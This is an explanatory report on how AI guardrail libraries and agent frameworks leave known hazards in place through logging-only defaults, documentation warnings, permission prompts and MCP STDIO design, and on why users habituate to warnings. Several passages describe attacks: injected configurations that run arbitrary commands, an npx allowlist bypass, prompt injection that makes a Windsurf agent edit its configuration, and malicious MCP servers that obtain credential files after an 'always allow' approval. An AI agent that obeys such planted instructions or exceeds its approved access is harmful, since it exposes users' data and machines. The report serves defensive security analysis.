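# Do warnings and logs reduce the residual risk of AI guardrail and agent tools?

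## What is residual risk, and how could a warning or a log reduce it?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a product's makers and users have taken protective measures. In AI software, those measures range from removing a dangerous feature to logging a problem after it occurs, and developers often count both as mitigation. But a warning or log entry does not remove the danger, and it reduces the risk only if someone sees it and acts on it.

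A guardrail is a check on a model's inputs, outputs or actions that can block, change or merely record what it finds. The company Guardrails AI makes a software library of these checks, including one that detects personal details. In a demonstration in its *Use on_fail Actions*, this check receives a greeting that contains a man's name and email address. The demonstration uses the default response to a failed check, "noop", short for "no operation". The software detects the name and address, logs the failure and returns the text unchanged, with validation marked "False". The demonstration program then prints "guarded just fine". With the setting "exception", the same check raises an error instead of returning the text. With "fix", it replaces the name and address with placeholders. The detector works equally well under all three settings, but "noop" leaves the personal details in the output.

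### The basic terms

The terms hazard, risk and residual risk come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. The guide covers injury and damage to property or the environment. For software, harm also includes lost data, stolen money and exposed secrets.

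ISO/IEC accept that every product carries some residual risk, and they treat a product as safe when that risk is tolerable. The important questions are whether the remaining risk is as small as the maker believes and who bears it. A draft revision of the main standard for machine design, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), separates the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after both the designer's and the user's measures. A guardrail that ships in logging mode leaves the customer with nearly all of the original risk. The customer may then switch it to blocking, or may never learn that the setting exists.

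The stakes are higher with agents, which are AI models that act through tools, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent framework is the software that connects the model to those tools and manages its actions. A typical hazard is that an agent can run any shell command, meaning any instruction a person could type to the operating system. Many frameworks address this with a permission prompt, which is a request for the user to allow or deny one action before it runs.

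### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US workplace version, has five levels: eliminate the hazard, substitute something safer, put an engineered barrier in the way, change how people work (administrative controls), and give them protective equipment. The top three rank above the others because they work without much human interaction. For a similar reason, ISO/IEC put safe design first, guards second and information for users last. Protection built into the design is likely to stay effective, but guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users might not follow the information.

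The US military's version matters here because it covers software as well as hardware. In Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), warning devices rank fourth of five, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank fifth. The department also reserves its "eliminated" probability level for hazards that are no longer present, and bars engineers from using it on the strength of any amount of warning or training. (How far such rankings bind anyone in law is a separate matter.)

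The ranking is a rule of thumb about general effectiveness, and there are decent reasons to depart from it. The CDC acknowledges that elimination can be the hardest measure to fit into an existing process, and that a substitute may bring its own risks. In her 2008 computer security paper, *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor generally advised keeping people out of security-critical tasks wherever possible and using warnings as a last resort. But she also saw that a person may know things about the context that software cannot easily capture, such as whether an odd email attachment makes sense coming from this sender this week. Similarly, when an agent issues a command to delete a folder, the user may be the only one who knows whether the folder matters.

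Controls also differ by purpose, wherever they sit in the hierarchy. O'Reilly's *Understanding the Goals of Controls* distinguishes preventive controls, which try to stop a loss before it occurs, from detective controls, which detect violations, and corrective controls, which try to reverse the impact. A detective control therefore averts no loss until a person or another program acts on what it finds. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tells their managers to give priority to prevention.

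None of these rankings lists a permission prompt or an agent's log by name, but their logic carries over.

| Measure | Place in the hierarchy | Type | What its effect depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an agent's shell tool | Elimination | Preventive | Nobody's attention |
| Sandbox: an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach | Guard | Preventive | Correct configuration |
| Guardrail that blocks or edits | Guard | Preventive | The detector's accuracy |
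| Permission prompt | Warning with a gate attached | Preventive | The user's judgement of each action |
| On-screen warning | Warning | Preventive | The user noticing and obeying |
| Alert: a logged event that software marks for human attention | Warning device | Detective | Staff responding in time |
| Log without alerts | Procedure | Detective | Somebody opening it |
| Documentation of the hazard | Information for users | Preventive | The reader finding the page beforehand |

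The word "guardrail" can mislead here, because an AI guardrail set to "noop" has at best the effect of a warning. *Identifying Hazard Control Options*, a worksheet from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, classes physical guardrails as engineering controls and warnings as administrative controls.

The permission prompt is the hardest row to classify. Like a guard, it holds the action back until somebody answers, which puts it at the active extreme of Cranor's passive-to-active scale of security messages. But whether a dangerous command runs depends on how a person reads it, so the prompt shares the weakness of warnings. Google's advice to app makers, in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, combines the two approaches by strictly limiting the agent's tools and permissions and requiring human approval for high-impact operations.

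Logging has a similar role in AI security advice. The security nonprofit OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more power to act than is safe. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) lists logging among measures that "will not prevent Excessive Agency, but can limit the level of damage caused".

Documentation may not belong in the hierarchy at all. The 2024 draft of GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a set of rules for federal managers, defines accepting a risk as taking no action on it, and reducing a risk as acting to lower its likelihood or magnitude. A developer who describes a hazard on a page that no user reads has accepted the risk.

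### The steps that must succeed

The communication-human information processing model (C-HIP) is warning researchers' standard account of how a message leads to safe behaviour. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a message that travels from a source through a channel to a receiver, who must pay attention to it and understand it. The receiver's attitudes, beliefs and motivation come next, followed by behaviour. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) treats every stage at the receiver as a point where the process can stop.

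Cranor adapted the model to computers. She added the receiver's capabilities, because people sometimes cannot do what security software requires, and interference, because an attacker may block or fake the message. She meant her framework as a checklist and cautioned that people may skip or repeat steps. Four steps are enough for a rough calculation.

To reduce risk, a warning must reach the user. It won't appear on screen if the detector misses the danger, and if it is in a manual, only people who open the manual will see it.

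The user must notice a warning, and its placement strongly affects whether they do. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning on a file cabinet they were handling. In contrast, Cranor cites studies in which some people had never noticed the lock icon in their web browser.

The user must understand the warning. Wogalter and colleagues say a complete warning has four parts: a word such as "danger" to attract attention, a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and an instruction for avoiding it. A permission prompt that shows a line of code and two buttons provides perhaps one of these, and only to a user who can read the code.

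Finally, the user must obey the warning. A user who fully understands it may still doubt it or care more about finishing the job it interrupted.

A log depends on more steps than a warning, because its reader usually arrives after the event. The software must record the event, and somebody must read the entry and recognise what it means among all the harmless ones. That person must then act, or get someone else to act, while there is still harm to avoid. How much time they have depends heavily on the kind of harm. If an agent copies a customer database out over three days, somebody who reads the log on the first evening could stop most of the copying. In the Guardrails AI example, the program may send the address on within moments of the log entry, too soon for any reader to stop it.

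### Putting numbers on the two chains

Let R0 be the number of harms to expect with the hazard in place and neither a warning nor a log at work. Let W be the probability that the warning prevents a given harm, and L the probability that the log does. The number of harms that remain is then

R = R0(1 − W)(1 − L)

W and L are each the product of the success probabilities of their steps, where each probability applies only to cases that reached that step. The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

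Suppose a warning appears in 90% of dangerous cases, and users notice half of the warnings that appear, understand 80% of those they notice and obey 60% of those they understand. The warning then prevents a fraction W = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.216 of the expected harms. Suppose also that the software logs 95% of dangerous events, somebody reads 20% of those entries and understands 70% of what they read, half of the understood entries lead to action, and half of the actions come in time. The log then prevents a fraction L = 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.033 of the remaining harms. Out of 100 expected harms, the warning prevents almost 22 and the log fewer than 3 more, so about 76 (100 × 0.784 × 0.967) still happen.

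Each step in the warning chain succeeds at least half the time, but a warning prevents harm only if every step succeeds, so their success rates multiply. The next table shows, for each step, the harms that would remain if that step never failed and the others stayed as they are.

| Step | Invented success rate | Harms left if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning appears | 0.90 | 73 |
| User notices it | 0.50 | 55 |
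| User understands it | 0.80 | 71 |
| User obeys it | 0.60 | 62 |
| Software records the event | 0.95 | 76 |
| Somebody reads the entry | 0.20 | 65 |
| Reader understands it | 0.70 | 75 |
| Reader acts | 0.50 | 73 |
| Action comes in time | 0.50 | 73 |

A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so the chance of noticing limits this warning to 0.5, and the chance of reading limits this log to 0.2. More thorough recording is probably the easiest improvement for a developer to ship, but it would make almost no difference here. To reduce 100 harms to 10 with a warning alone, each of its four steps would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

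The formula also assumes that the warning and the log fail independently, which is doubtful when one person is responsible for both. A developer too rushed to read a prompt probably won't read the log either. This hardly matters with the weak figures above, where the total ranges from about 75, if the log catches only harms that the warning missed, to about 78, if it catches only harms that the warning would have stopped. It matters a lot with strong controls. If W and L were both 0.8, 4 harms in 100 would remain if the failures were independent, and 20 if they overlapped completely. A deliberate attacker makes matters worse, since he can look for cases in which both fail.

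Logs have one benefit that the formula does not include. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording model use, partly to help reconstruct incidents. A developer who traces a leak this way and then switches the guardrail from "noop" to "fix" lowers R0 for everyone who uses the software later.

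## How do AI guardrail and agent frameworks leave known hazards in place?

When developers of guardrails and agent frameworks leave a known hazard in place, they usually log the problem and let the program continue, describe it in the documentation, put it behind an option with an alarming name, or ask the user to watch for trouble. One product may do several of these. Most of this is public, and much of the evidence comes from the developers' own manuals.

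### Record and continue

Under the "noop" setting in the Guardrails AI library, a failed check is easy to miss. The library records the failure in a history inside the program but still puts the original text into a field called "validated_output". The developer's code probably reads that field next, since its name suggests that it holds the safe version. Nobody learns that the check failed unless the developer also wrote code to inspect the history or the validation result.

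Guardrails AI listed "noop" as the default action in November 2025 and still did in July 2026. The entry for "noop" in the company's *Error and Remediation* begins "Do nothing." The company recommends exceptions for complex applications, mainly because they give programmers more flexibility in handling errors. Of the seven built-in actions, only "noop" and "exception" work with streaming, where an application displays text while the model is still writing it. A developer therefore has no built-in way to remove an email address from a streaming chatbot's reply without stopping the reply.

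AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers the same behaviour for a narrower purpose. A guardrail in its Bedrock service can block harmful content, mask personal details or only detect a problem. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* presents detect mode as a trial in which the developer runs the guardrail without affecting customers, looks for false positives and false negatives, adjusts the settings and then turns on blocking. In its example, a violence filter at its highest strength flags a text even though the filter's confidence is low, and the developer may lower the strength before turning on blocking. Used this way, detect mode reduces risk indirectly, by making later blocking more accurate. But the developer has to turn on blocking by hand, and a guardrail left in detect mode has the same effect as "noop".

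OpenAI Guardrails, a library that adds checks to calls to OpenAI's models, by contrast blocks violations by default. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a violation raises an exception, which halts the program unless the developer has written code to handle it. A developer can set "suppress_tripwire" to true and inspect the results instead. Blocking was still the default in OpenAI's March 2026 documentation.

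That default only helps if the check runs. If a check fails to run, for example because its settings name a model that doesn't exist, the library by default reports that the tripwire did not go off and carries on. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although engineers normally call a device fail-safe if it moves to a safe state when it breaks. OpenAI also offers a "Fail-Secure Mode" that raises an exception, but the developer has to turn it on. In Fail-Safe Mode, one misspelled model name gives a check a false negative rate of 100%, and a program that looks only at the tripwire result can't distinguish a broken check from a harmless message. The argument for Fail-Safe Mode is that an outage in one check would otherwise take down the whole application.

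The software company Mend has a library with an interface very similar to OpenAI's. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, however, the library by default returns the results of a failed check without raising an exception, and developers must turn on blocking. The library also lets requests continue when a check crashes, as Mend's *Error handling* describes, although it sets a separate flag, "execution_failed", that developers can check. A developer who moved an application from OpenAI's library to Mend's could therefore lose blocking without intending to.

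### Warn in the documentation: the MCP dispute

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools. It donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025 but remained responsible for the official software development kits (SDKs), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. In 2026, a security company and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether one of MCP's basic features was a vulnerability.

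An AI application reaches a tool through a program called an MCP server. One way to connect the two is STDIO, short for standard input and output. The application starts the server on the same computer, and they exchange text through the channels that every program has for input and output. The application first has to know which program to start, and it takes this from its configuration:

1. The configuration names a command, such as "python", and its arguments, such as "myapp.py".
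2. The SDK hands both to the operating system, which starts the program with the application's privileges.
3. The SDK tries to open an MCP conversation with the new program.
4. If the program isn't an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but the command has already run.

Cantina, a security company, traced this path through the official Python and TypeScript code. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives an example that replaces "python" with a command that deletes the machine's files. This is a problem only when an outsider can influence the configuration through a web form, a network request or a file that an agent can edit.

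OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, described the design as a "critical, systemic vulnerability". OX's researchers ran their own commands on six live commercial platforms. They also got a harmless test version of a malicious server into 9 of 11 MCP registries, the catalogues where developers find servers. Their work led to at least ten entries in the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities.

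OX sells security software and used the same page to advertise new features that detect the problem, which is a reason to be careful with its largest numbers. The 150 million downloads include copies in programs whose developers hard-coded the command, so no outsider can change it. The figure of 200,000 vulnerable servers is an upper estimate. The six platforms are much better evidence because OX ran commands on them.

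OX had contacted Anthropic in January. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own secure gateway for agents, Anthropic replied that starting a program is an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reported another reply, in which Anthropic said there was no valid vulnerability because the user must give explicit permission for the file change.

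That argument about permission applies to a coding tool that asks before it edits its configuration, but not to LangFlow or Windsurf. In LangFlow, a web-based tool for building AI applications, an attacker could obtain a session token without logging in and then submit a command through the MCP settings. LangFlow's makers designed it for local use, but OX found 915 copies on the public internet. In Windsurf, a code editor, malicious web content could make the agent change the configuration and run a command without any further action by the user.

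Other developers gave answers similar to Anthropic's. flyingpenguin reported that LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, held application authors responsible for checking untrusted input. FastMCP's developers replied that STDIO starts a program by design. Google's Gemini-CLI team called this behavior a known issue with no fix planned soon.

Individual projects therefore had to make the repairs. The table uses the status reported in OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* and the company's related posts.

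| Project | How an outsider could choose the command | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Logging in and adding a server | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| DocsGPT | Altering a network request to select a hidden STDIO option | Patched on the official website |
| Letta | Altering a network request in the same way | Patched on the official website |
| Upsonic | Passing a malicious argument to a permitted command | Warning added from version 0.72.0 |
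| LangFlow | Obtaining a session token without logging in | Report acknowledged after two months |
| Windsurf | Planting instructions in web content | Reported, with no patch listed |

Upsonic and the AI workflow builder Flowise both restricted users to an allowlist of approved commands, and Flowise also removed special characters from the input. OX bypassed both tools' protections because the allowlists permitted "npx", a standard tool for running JavaScript packages, which has an option that runs any command. Upsonic then added a warning, but a user who ignores it faces the same hazard as before.

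#### Is starting a program a vulnerability?

The best defence of Anthropic's position came from another security vendor. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026) accepted OX's technical findings but objected to the conclusion. STDIO is meant to start local programs, and many ordinary developer tools also run commands from configuration files. Jupyter, the notebook software that data scientists use, has worked this way for about a decade. Hirschberg argues that the vulnerability arises in the downstream products, where untrusted input reaches the command.

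A software developer commenting under the Tom's Hardware article objected that an attacker who supplies both the startup command and the server can put the malicious code in the server. The command would then look normal, so no check on it in the SDK would help.

This argument holds for malicious servers but is weaker for LangFlow, where the attacker supplied only a configuration. A platform that let users choose only from a fixed catalogue of approved servers, as Cantina recommends, would prevent that attacker from entering one. A list of permitted program names offers much less protection, as npx showed. OX proposed both restrictions to Anthropic, and they should be judged separately.

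Hirschberg also conceded that developer tools rely on a person to review a configuration file before it takes effect. This matters more for agents than for older tools because an agent can write the file itself after a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content that it reads. As a remedy, Hirschberg prefers the approach of direnv, a tool that asks for approval again whenever its configuration file changes.

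#### What changed afterwards

After OX's first report, Anthropic added advice to its security policy that developers should use STDIO adapters "with caution". flyingpenguin pointed out that this changed a document but not the code. The maintainers already understood the hazard. Cantina quotes the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" from their meeting notes of 31 March 2026, about two weeks before OX published.

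By July 2026, the project had stated more clearly who is responsible. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that the SDK does not protect an application from a malicious STDIO server, since the server can run any code once the application starts it. The transport "is not a sandbox", and anyone who wants isolation must provide it. Flaws that an attacker can reach over a remote connection, or that allow escape from a sandbox, still count as vulnerabilities. This is useful guidance for developers, but it doesn't protect the customers of a developer who never reads it.

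In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) called the July revision of the Model Context Protocol the largest since its launch and argued that it moves even more security work from the protocol to developers. The topics of the project's security group still include process isolation for STDIO and ways for applications to verify the programs they start.

### A documented hazard that criminals exploited: Ray

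OX demonstrated its attacks in research, but criminals carried out the attacks on Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI workloads across many computers. The company Anyscale leads Ray's development. Ray's jobs interface runs code it receives over the network, and for years it required no authentication, so anyone who could reach the interface could use the whole cluster.

Security researchers reported this in 2023, and it received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale disputed the report on the grounds that Ray is designed to run code and that it had already told users in the documentation to keep Ray inside a controlled network.

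In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for about seven months. They stole credentials and used the victims' hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo argued that the dispute over the vulnerability had made matters worse, because some security scanners did not flag it once the vendor rejected it. Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet.

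Oligo reported a second campaign in November 2025, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. An exposed server is not necessarily compromised, and Ray had also become more popular. Still, the instruction to keep Ray on a private network had been available throughout, and attacks on people who didn't follow it had been publicized for two years. Ray's developers added built-in token authentication in late 2025, at first as an option.

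Anyscale described Ray accurately. A company that followed the instructions was much safer than one that didn't, so the documentation probably prevented some break-ins. It could not protect a cluster whose operator had missed the page or opened the wrong port.

### Options with alarming names

Toolmakers can also disable a dangerous feature until a developer sets an option whose name is a warning. LangChain's agent for analysing data tables runs Python code that a model writes, and it won't start until the developer sets "allow_dangerous_code" to true. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a "--dangerously-skip-permissions" switch that turns off its permission prompts.

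Such an option is better than a sentence in a manual, because the hazard stays blocked unless a programmer changes the option. A programmer who does change it gets only brief protection, because they type the name once or copy it from a tutorial. The people who later use the application never see the name.

OX proposed such an option to Anthropic, called "allow_unsafe_command_execution". OX's own sample code includes the flag with a harmless command that starts "myapp.py". According to flyingpenguin, OX wanted to make the flag mandatory only for configurations with dynamic arguments, meaning values that the program receives while it runs. But an ordinary function that receives the word "python" can't detect whether the programmer wrote it or a stranger typed it into a form. The SDK would probably have to require the flag for everybody, and a warning that appears in every working program soon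 becomes uninformative.

A small agent framework called llmist handles this more sensibly. According to its *MCP Security*, llmist permits a set list of commands and blocks any other unless the developer sets "trust: true". Common servers never need the flag, so its presence in a program still shows that someone has allowed an unlisted command. The framework's developers admit that the list is not sufficient, since a permitted npx command can still install a malicious package. Even so, a short list and one override are enough to stop unlisted commands from running without deliberate approval.

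### Ask the user to watch for trouble

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires applications that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. It only recommends ("SHOULD") running the server in a sandbox. This reverses the hierarchy of controls, which ranks guards such as sandboxes above warnings.

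Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server*, the proposal for this consent screen, gives as one motive that users become comfortable running commands labelled "MCP servers" without proper scrutiny. The consent screen still relies on their scrutiny, since it shows them the command and asks them to check it. This is an improvement on running the command silently, and a user who knows the command line might well catch a crude attack. Later sections examine how often people catch such attacks.

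The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a server can often gain new capabilities or data access after a user has approved it, without a new approval request. It describes a demonstration involving WhatsApp messages, in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after its second use, so even a careful user could not have caught the attack by reading the original instruction more closely.

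The NSA also found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. Users of those implementations who miss a problem when it happens have little to examine afterwards.

*MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a related weakness in Claude Code that OX reported in September 2026. A malicious server asked to open a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file of a type that stores passwords and keys, and received it without the user being asked again. OX ran the test with Haiku 3.5, an old and small model, so a current model might have refused. But according to OX, Anthropic replied that "always allow" is documented to work this way, and that a model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. On that reasoning, the only security boundary in this case was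 the user's earlier approval, which was given for a different file.

Microsoft relied on users in a similar way in November 2025, when it began testing agents that work in the background of Windows 11. It warned on a support page that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead it to steal data or install malware. Microsoft left the features off by default, allowed only administrators to turn them on, and told people to understand the security implications first.

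The news site Ars Technica gathered responses from critics. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, said that users may not understand a permission prompt, or may start clicking "yes" out of habit, and that the prompt then no longer works as a security boundary. Another critic saw the warning mainly as legal cover for Microsoft.

The critics were perhaps a little unfair to the default, which leaves the feature off. The computer does not have the hazard unless someone enables the feature, and this protection requires no attention from the owner. The criticism applies fully once an administrator turns the agents on, particularly on a shared computer, where the other users may not have read the warnings.

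### Should the deployer decide?

Developers who leave a hazard in place usually say the decision belongs to the deployer, the person or company that puts the software into use. They have three good arguments for this, which apply to these cases to varying degrees.

A general framework must serve purposes that its makers can't predict. A company may need to start an unusual program through MCP, and a hospital may want a guardrail to record names without deleting them. This justifies offering the dangerous behaviour, but not necessarily making it the default. OpenAI's library blocks violations by default but lets a developer suppress the block, and llmist lets a developer run any program by adding one word. The flexibility argument was particularly weak for Ray, because authentication restricts who may submit code without limiting what the code can do.

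A safer default can break programs that already work. If the MCP SDKs accepted only listed commands, every developer with a custom server would have to change something. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, told ITPro that Anthropic's refusal to patch suggested that a fix would be hard without breaking functionality. Still, developers accept such disruption when they want the result enough. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) shows that the July revision removed sessions from the protocol, so servers that need to remember something between calls must now do it another way. Kale describes the wider revision as an improvement in scaling, with a new 12-month policy for phasing out features. The maintainers could phase in a safer way to start servers on a similar schedule.

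**Local knowledge** is the strongest of the three. Only the deployer knows whether strangers can reach a server, whether it runs in a sandbox, or how many false alarms customers will tolerate. Some vendors rejected OX's reports because their products already ran the commands in a sandbox. OX agreed that sandboxing kept attackers away from other users' data, though not from free computing power. Bedrock has a detect mode because AWS can't know in advance which filter strength suits a particular application.

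But the deployer has to know about the hazard and be able to control it. The LangFlow and Ray operators who left their servers on the public internet presumably didn't know about it, or had forgotten. Flowise's developers knew and wrote a filter, as Anthropic's position required, but OX bypassed it in one step. OX's researchers told ITPro that "Developers are not security engineers". OX sells security engineering, so it has an interest in saying this, but Flowise is decent evidence for it.

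OX counted more than 200 affected open-source projects. If 200 projects each had a 90% chance of handling the hazard correctly, an invented and rather generous figure, about 20 would still get it wrong. A safe default in the shared SDK would need to be implemented correctly only once, though it would cover only the part of the problem that the SDK can control.

Sometimes a framework has information that the deployer lacks. When a check in OpenAI's library fails to run, the library detects the error, but by default it reports the same tripwire result as it would for a clean message. A deployer who looks only at that result can't tell that the check failed, however well they know the local situation.

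## Why do people stop noticing repeated warnings?

People stop noticing repeated warnings largely because of habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Habituation is involuntary, so a user who means to read every permission prompt will probably still give the hundredth less attention than the first. People also dismiss warnings because most of them turn out to be false, and they overlook dangers that rarely appear. Changing a warning's design can slow habituation, but it does little about false alarms or rare dangers.

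### What habituation is

Habituation is a basic form of learning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence of it in every organism that biologists have examined, from single-celled protozoa to people. It helps an animal save energy for things that affect its survival.

The standard account, dual-process theory, dates from 1970. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. At the next warning, the brain automatically compares what it sees with that model and responds less if they match. If they differ, the response returns, which psychologists call sensitization. The model also fades when the warning doesn't appear for a while, so the response partly recovers.

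Three other things can look the same from outside, because in each case the user clicks "OK" without reading.

| Cause | What happens | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The brain responds less to a familiar stimulus | A new appearance, or a break from the warning |
| Habit | A cue sets off a learned action, such as clicking "OK" | Requiring a different action |
| Fatigue | A tired person responds less to everything | Rest |
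| Reasoned dismissal | The user concludes that the warning is probably false, or not worth the effort | Fewer false warnings |

In the model of warnings that Conzola and Wogalter use, habituation affects attention, near the start of the process, and habit affects behaviour, at the end. Researchers can separate habituation from fatigue by showing people something new, because a habituated person responds to it at full strength while a tired person still responds weakly.

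### What the first brain scans found

Until about 2015, researchers mostly inferred habituation from what people clicked. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for it directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further exposures. EEJournal's *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015) quoted a news report that described a "large overall drop" after 13 exposures.

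The team also tested a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. Brain activity fell less with this design, and so did attention as measured by mouse movement. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) reports similar experiments, with 25 people in the scanner and 80 in the mouse-tracking test.

The brain seems to get used to security warnings much as it does to other repeated images. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people security warnings and ordinary software screenshots six times each. Some brain areas responded more strongly to the warnings, but in those areas the response fell at a similar rate for both kinds of image. Activity rose with repetition in parts of a brain network linked to mind wandering. Images that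 people saw only once still produced a stronger response in almost every case, which is evidence against general fatigue as the cause of the decline.

A weaker brain response does not prove that people ignore the warning, since a user could recognise a familiar warning at a glance and obey it. Neuroscientists still debate whether the response drops because neurons need time to recover or because the brain puts less effort into processing what it expects, and recent work suggests both. *Neural Signatures of User-Centered Security* (Neupane, Saxena and colleagues, 2014), another fMRI study, is more hopeful. It found strong activity in areas for attention and decision-making when people dealt with malware warnings. Both findings can be true, because a strong response can still shrink with repetition. Researchers had to measure what people do to find out whether the shrinking matters.

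### Five days in a scanner

Vance and colleagues ran two experiments, one on attention and one on behaviour. For the first, they recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29. A scanner fault reduced the group to 15, who came in at the same time each day for five consecutive days. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each while the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Of these, 160 were security warnings. Twenty warnings appeared four times each with a fixed appearance, and another 20 appeared four times each with changes (an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom). The participants rated how severe each message was, which kept them engaged.

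Attention fell both within each day and across the week. The average number of fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, fell about 19%, from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Total looking time fell from 2.35 seconds to 2.08. "Stopped noticing" therefore overstates what happened in the scanner, since people still looked at the images for most of the three seconds.

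Attention to repeated warnings recovered only partly overnight. By the paper's estimates, each repeat within a day reduced the number of fixations on a warning by about 0.25, or roughly 0.76 over three repeats. About 0.37, or half of that loss, was regained overnight. The brain scans also showed recovery at the start of the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth. Attention to the polymorphic warnings declined more slowly but recovered no better overnight.

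An earlier paper on the five-day scans, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), described habituation as an obligatory response of the nervous system, not wilful carelessness. That is a fair reading of the attention data, but participants in the scanner had nothing to gain by ignoring a warning and did not have to decide whether to obey one.

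### Three weeks in an app store

In the second experiment, students had to make that decision. Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told the students that somebody else ran it. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three of ten apps, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling web-browsing data. Every student had to pass a quiz on these permissions. Under the instructions, students could lose their course credit for reviewing too many risky apps.

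The analysis includes the 102 students, out of 134 who started, who completed at least seven days. They saw 7,248 warnings, about five per person per day, and 2,695 of these listed a forbidden permission. Adherence is the share of those 2,695 cases in which the student rejected the app.

| Warning | Students | Adherence at the start | Adherence after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed appearance | 55 | 87% | 55% |
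| Polymorphic | 47 | 87% | 76% |
| Both groups | 102 | 87% | 64% |

With the fixed warning, the share of risky apps that students installed anyway rose from 13% to 45%. They knew the rule, and the warning named the danger in plain words, so poor understanding probably doesn't explain the increase.

The paper's statistical model shows how small losses add up. Let p be the probability that a typical student rejects a risky app, and n the number of warnings the student has already seen. Leaving out the effect of breaks, the estimate for the fixed warning is

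ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.08 − 0.027n

Each warning reduces the odds that a student will reject a risky app by under 3%, but the odds halve after about 26 warnings, or five to six days in this experiment. After 71 warnings, the average number over the full three weeks, the formula gives a 54% chance of rejection, close to the observed 55%. With the polymorphic warning, the odds take about 58 warnings to halve. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next risky app, though this estimate is imprecise.

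Habituation may not explain the whole decline in adherence. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned to ignore the warnings as false alarms (the "crying wolf" effect). Vance and colleagues reply that installing risky apps was equally harmless in both groups, yet adherence stayed much higher in the polymorphic group. This is a good argument that habituation, or something close to it, caused the 21-point gap between the groups. But adherence also fell by 11 points in the polymorphic group, and crying wolf, boredom with the three-week task or leftover habituation could each explain that drop.

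### What a changing appearance can and cannot do

The polymorphic design prevented about two-thirds of the loss, which is a large benefit for a cosmetic change. It had 16 versions, half of them animated, and each student got a new set of four every four days. All the students in that group noticed the changes, and the design still worked. Anderson said in BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications* that even a few variations can help a lot, and that the trick is to hold people's attention "without being annoyed". Three weeks may be too short to find out how annoying animated warnings become.

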